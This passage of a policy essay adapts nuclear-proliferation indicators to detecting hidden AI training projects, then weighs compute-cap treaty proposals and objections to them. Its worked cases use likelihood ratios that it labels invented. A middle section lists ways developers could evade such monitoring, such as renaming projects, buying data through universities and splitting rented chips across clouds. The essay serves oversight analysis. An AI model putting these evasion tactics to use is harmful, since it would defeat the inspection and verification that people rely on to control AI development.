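| (vi) Weapon work | Warhead simulations and explosive tests | Training on hazardous data | Staff, data suppliers, evaluators with full access | Loses: traffic does not reveal what a model is learning | Changes: virus data is informative, hacking skill is not | Keeps: for virus data, if an insider talks |
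| (vii) Delivery systems | Long-range missiles | Agents with outside access; links to weapons | The developer; contracts reveal some links | Loses: internet access is standard | Loses: agents are an ordinary product | Changes: links to weapons matter, but harm can travel online |
| (viii) Motive | Regional tension, offset by alliances | Commercial and national rivalry | Anyone | Loses: the owner and the tenants all compete | Loses: every leading developer is racing | Keeps: weakly, as most states in tense regions never sought a bomb |
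| (ix) Military involvement | Officers helping to run a civil plant | A ministry's control over training or publication | The contracting parties; courts and journalists in part | Loses: sharing a provider with an army means little | Changes: who can order a training run matters more than who buys | Changes: a military site makes no claim to be civil |

Five of the nine indicators keep their meaning for a hidden state project, but none do for a commercial cloud or a dedicated developer. This makes sense because Carlson wrote about states, and because a hidden site has no customers whose demand could innocently explain the signs. However, outsiders are least likely to see any of the signs at a hidden site.

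### Where the count misleads

Three invented cases, with invented likelihood ratios, show how far a simple count of the indicators can go wrong. Each case starts from a probability of 1 in 100.

A large commercial developer has more chips than its customers use and thousands more in warehouses. It sells agents that work online, competes fiercely, has a defence contract and limits what evaluators may publish. These are six of the nine indicators. Nearly all companies of its size show the first four, so those have a likelihood ratio of 1. If the contract has a ratio of 1.1 and the limits on evaluators 1.3, the probability of a hidden project rises to about 1.4 per cent.

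A much smaller company rents 32,000 chips in a commercial cloud to run a customer-service chatbot. For three weeks, its traffic to the internet stops while traffic between its chips surges. In that time, the chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. The company refuses to explain, even to an auditor bound to secrecy, and a former employee reports that it has been buying laboratory data on how viruses spread.

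This company shows only three signs. The change in traffic might have a likelihood ratio of 5. The refusal multiplies that by 2 at most, because a secret new product would explain both the refusal and the change in traffic. The virus data might have a ratio of 10, since a customer-service company has no obvious use for it. Together, the three signs raise the probability to about 50 per cent, which is about 35 times the probability for the large developer with twice as many signs.

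In the third case, a ministry converts a warehouse into a data centre, obtains chips through a university and borrows engineers from civilian companies. Outsiders notice none of this, so they count no indicators. Suppose that each of the nine indicators is present in half of hidden projects and a tenth of innocent programmes, and that observers have a one-in-ten chance of noticing each indicator that is present. Finding none of the nine then lowers the probability of a hidden project only from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If observers never missed an indicator, the same result would lower it to about 1 in 20,000. Carlson is therefore right to be cautious about an apparent absence of indicators, mainly because observers miss so many of them rather than because of the indicators themselves.

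Finding one undeclared site could outweigh the absence of other signs. If the government had promised to declare every large site, the discovery might have a likelihood ratio of 50 and would raise the probability to about a third.

### What developers would tidy up

Developers can use a published list to see which signs to remove. Suppose that, once the list is public, the sign that appears in half of hidden projects and a tenth of innocent programmes is removed by nine out of ten developers who would have shown it while hiding a project. Suppose also that innocent developers, who have less reason to remove it, leave it in place. The sign would then appear in 5 per cent of hidden projects and 10 per cent of innocent programmes, which would make it slight evidence of innocence.

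Some signs are easy to remove. A company can rename a project, buy sensitive data through a university, or hold its defence contract in a subsidiary. It can split its rented chips among several clouds, though this would slow down a large training run. Altering electricity readings that someone else takes is much harder, and so is keeping false job logs consistent with those readings for months. Observers should therefore rely most on signs that are hard to fake, even if they look less dramatic.

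A list of indicators can also make honest developers behave worse. If withholding a model looks suspicious, a cautious company may release one it would rather withhold.

One answer is to keep the criteria secret. Versino, El Gebaly and colleagues (2013) note in *Integrating IAEA's Physical Model with JRC's The Big Table document search tool* that only the IAEA's safeguards department has access to the Physical Model. This gives a proliferator less information, although many of the listed items also appear in public export-control lists. Secret criteria would be harder to defend for companies, which could not know how to comply or challenge a verdict in court. A better compromise would be to publish the criteria but not which sites, jobs and dates the inspectors will check.

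### What a warning could trigger

How strong a warning must be depends on the action it would prompt. Acting is worthwhile if the benefit of acting on a correct suspicion, multiplied by the probability that it is correct, exceeds the cost of acting on a wrong one, multiplied by the probability that it is wrong. If the suspicion has a 5 per cent chance of being correct, the benefit must be about 20 times the cost. A confidential question about missing chip-hours easily meets that standard, but shutting down a cloud region that serves hospitals may not. If the chance is 56 per cent, the benefit can be slightly smaller than the cost.

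When the indicators give only a weak warning, the most sensible response is usually a better test, such as an inspection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models how secret programmes escape detection, cites an IAEA target of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions of material. If an AI inspection detected hedging at the same rate, with false alarms in 5 per cent of innocent cases, a clean result would lower a 5 per cent probability of hedging to about 0.5 per cent, and an adverse result would raise it to nearly 50 per cent. The paper also assumes that inspectors would miss only about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment, but this does not follow from the target, which covers only material that inspectors know about. Similarly, a clean inspection of one data centre reveals little about an undeclared one.

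Carlson complains that governments mostly react after a state has broken its agreement, when it may be too late. Export controls are the main preventive tool, but they affect only the items a state is trying to buy. In AI, refusing to sell a developer new chips does not affect the ones it already has.

Carlson therefore considers an approval process in which the United Nations Security Council could apply criteria like his to a planned enrichment or reprocessing programme and order the state to end it if the threat was unacceptable. He sees two difficulties. A state might pass at first and fail years later, when it would be very hard to make it close a working plant. The Council also cannot reliably enforce its orders, since Iran defied its resolutions for nine years and then obtained an agreement that let it continue enriching on a smaller scale.

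Both difficulties would be worse for AI. A data centre's tenants, models or purpose can change within weeks, so an approval would soon be out of date. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, are permanent members of the Council and can veto its decisions.

Carlson concludes that criteria can guide governments and industry but cannot solve the problem. He thinks the only sure way is to put the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle under multilateral control. Several countries would share enrichment centres, while fuel leasing, supply guarantees and fuel banks would assure other countries of fuel. States would then have much less need for their own plants, and their neighbours would have less to fear. "Sure" is too strong, because the host country could still seize a shared plant, although its partners would see it happen.

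The nearest AI equivalent would be a jointly run training centre that let member countries use its models without giving them the weights. Hatz describes a similar plan for nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international organisation control over dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could easily object to a training centre built around today's leading American companies for the same reason.

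### Limiting capacity whatever its purpose

Another approach is to limit what anybody may do, whatever their purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

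These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could lawfully use that much compute to train a comparable model from scratch. People could still use existing models.

These rules apply regardless of the owner's intentions, so a hospital with 20 of the chips would need monitoring as much as a defence ministry would. A cluster of 16 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24, so a single unmonitored cluster is not much of a threat today.

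Better algorithms would change that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, one H100 could do what 16 do now after about two and a half years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, it would take about a year and a half. The agreement therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable, and uses interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

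Like Plan A, the proposal leaves the chips in existence, so the breakout time could be very short. A monitored site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in about seven hours. Monitors would have to be able to stop a job themselves, because a report to a committee would arrive too late. The breakout time would shrink further if the stock of chips kept growing, as in Gan's model. Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the chips shortens the breakout time, and say that dismantling them and their supply chain might lengthen it to a decade or more. They prefer to keep the benefits of current AI and rely on strong verification and enforcement.

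Observers would still need some of Carlson's indicators, chiefly to find undeclared clusters. But their task would be easier, because an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its owner meant to do with it.

### Objections to a fixed limit

A rule that ignores intent cannot falsely accuse anyone of hedging, but it burdens everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Their main reply is that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

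This reply is persuasive if the risk is close to that high and the agreement would remove much of it. Scher and colleagues report that experts disagree about the risk, and they do not fully defend their own view that AI is so hard to make safe. Someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 could reasonably refuse to delay new medicines for decades. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the risk is, which none of the nine indicators measures.

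The agreement could also enable abuse of power, because it would concentrate chips in known places and require governments to monitor training and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built superintelligence could leave control of it with perhaps one to ten people. They suggest shared control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. They may be right about which danger is greater, but the restriction on research would be hard to keep narrow, since a government could use it to justify questioning almost any computer scientist.

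Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to the whole approach. They call it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" rules, which suit weapons, to a technology with so many uses. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They expect China to cheat while the United States complies, and they want Washington to deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access instead. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the part of the article containing the count-and-cap argument, and that they edited it.

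Their example is a good argument against trying to count harmful uses of a finished model. It is less convincing against a limit on training, because training needs large numbers of chips, which an inspector can count. Their alternative also depends on knowing where the chips are, since they want controls to cover even "the chips already in the wild". The political objection is stronger, because a limit that only one side observes would be worse for that side than no limit.

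McNamara (2024) raises a milder doubt in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, which is that governments would struggle to agree on which of AI's many dangers to cover. McNamara also notes that AI is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon once somebody has done the original work. A training limit partly avoids the first problem because it does not name a danger, but it would not stop people from copying a dangerous model that already exists.

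The nuclear record is more encouraging than Dodge and Hochberg's view that meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of treaty, covering the spread of nuclear weapons, the size of the superpowers' arsenals and nuclear tests. A perfectly hidden violation, however, would not be in the record. Weaker, earlier systems did fail, and inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

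Each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one, so Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and giving it powers that governments can extend quickly. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version that begins with transparency measures. Even a modest first stage would show how often ordinary developers have unexplained gaps in their logs or sudden changes in traffic. Analysts need those figures to replace the invented ratios.
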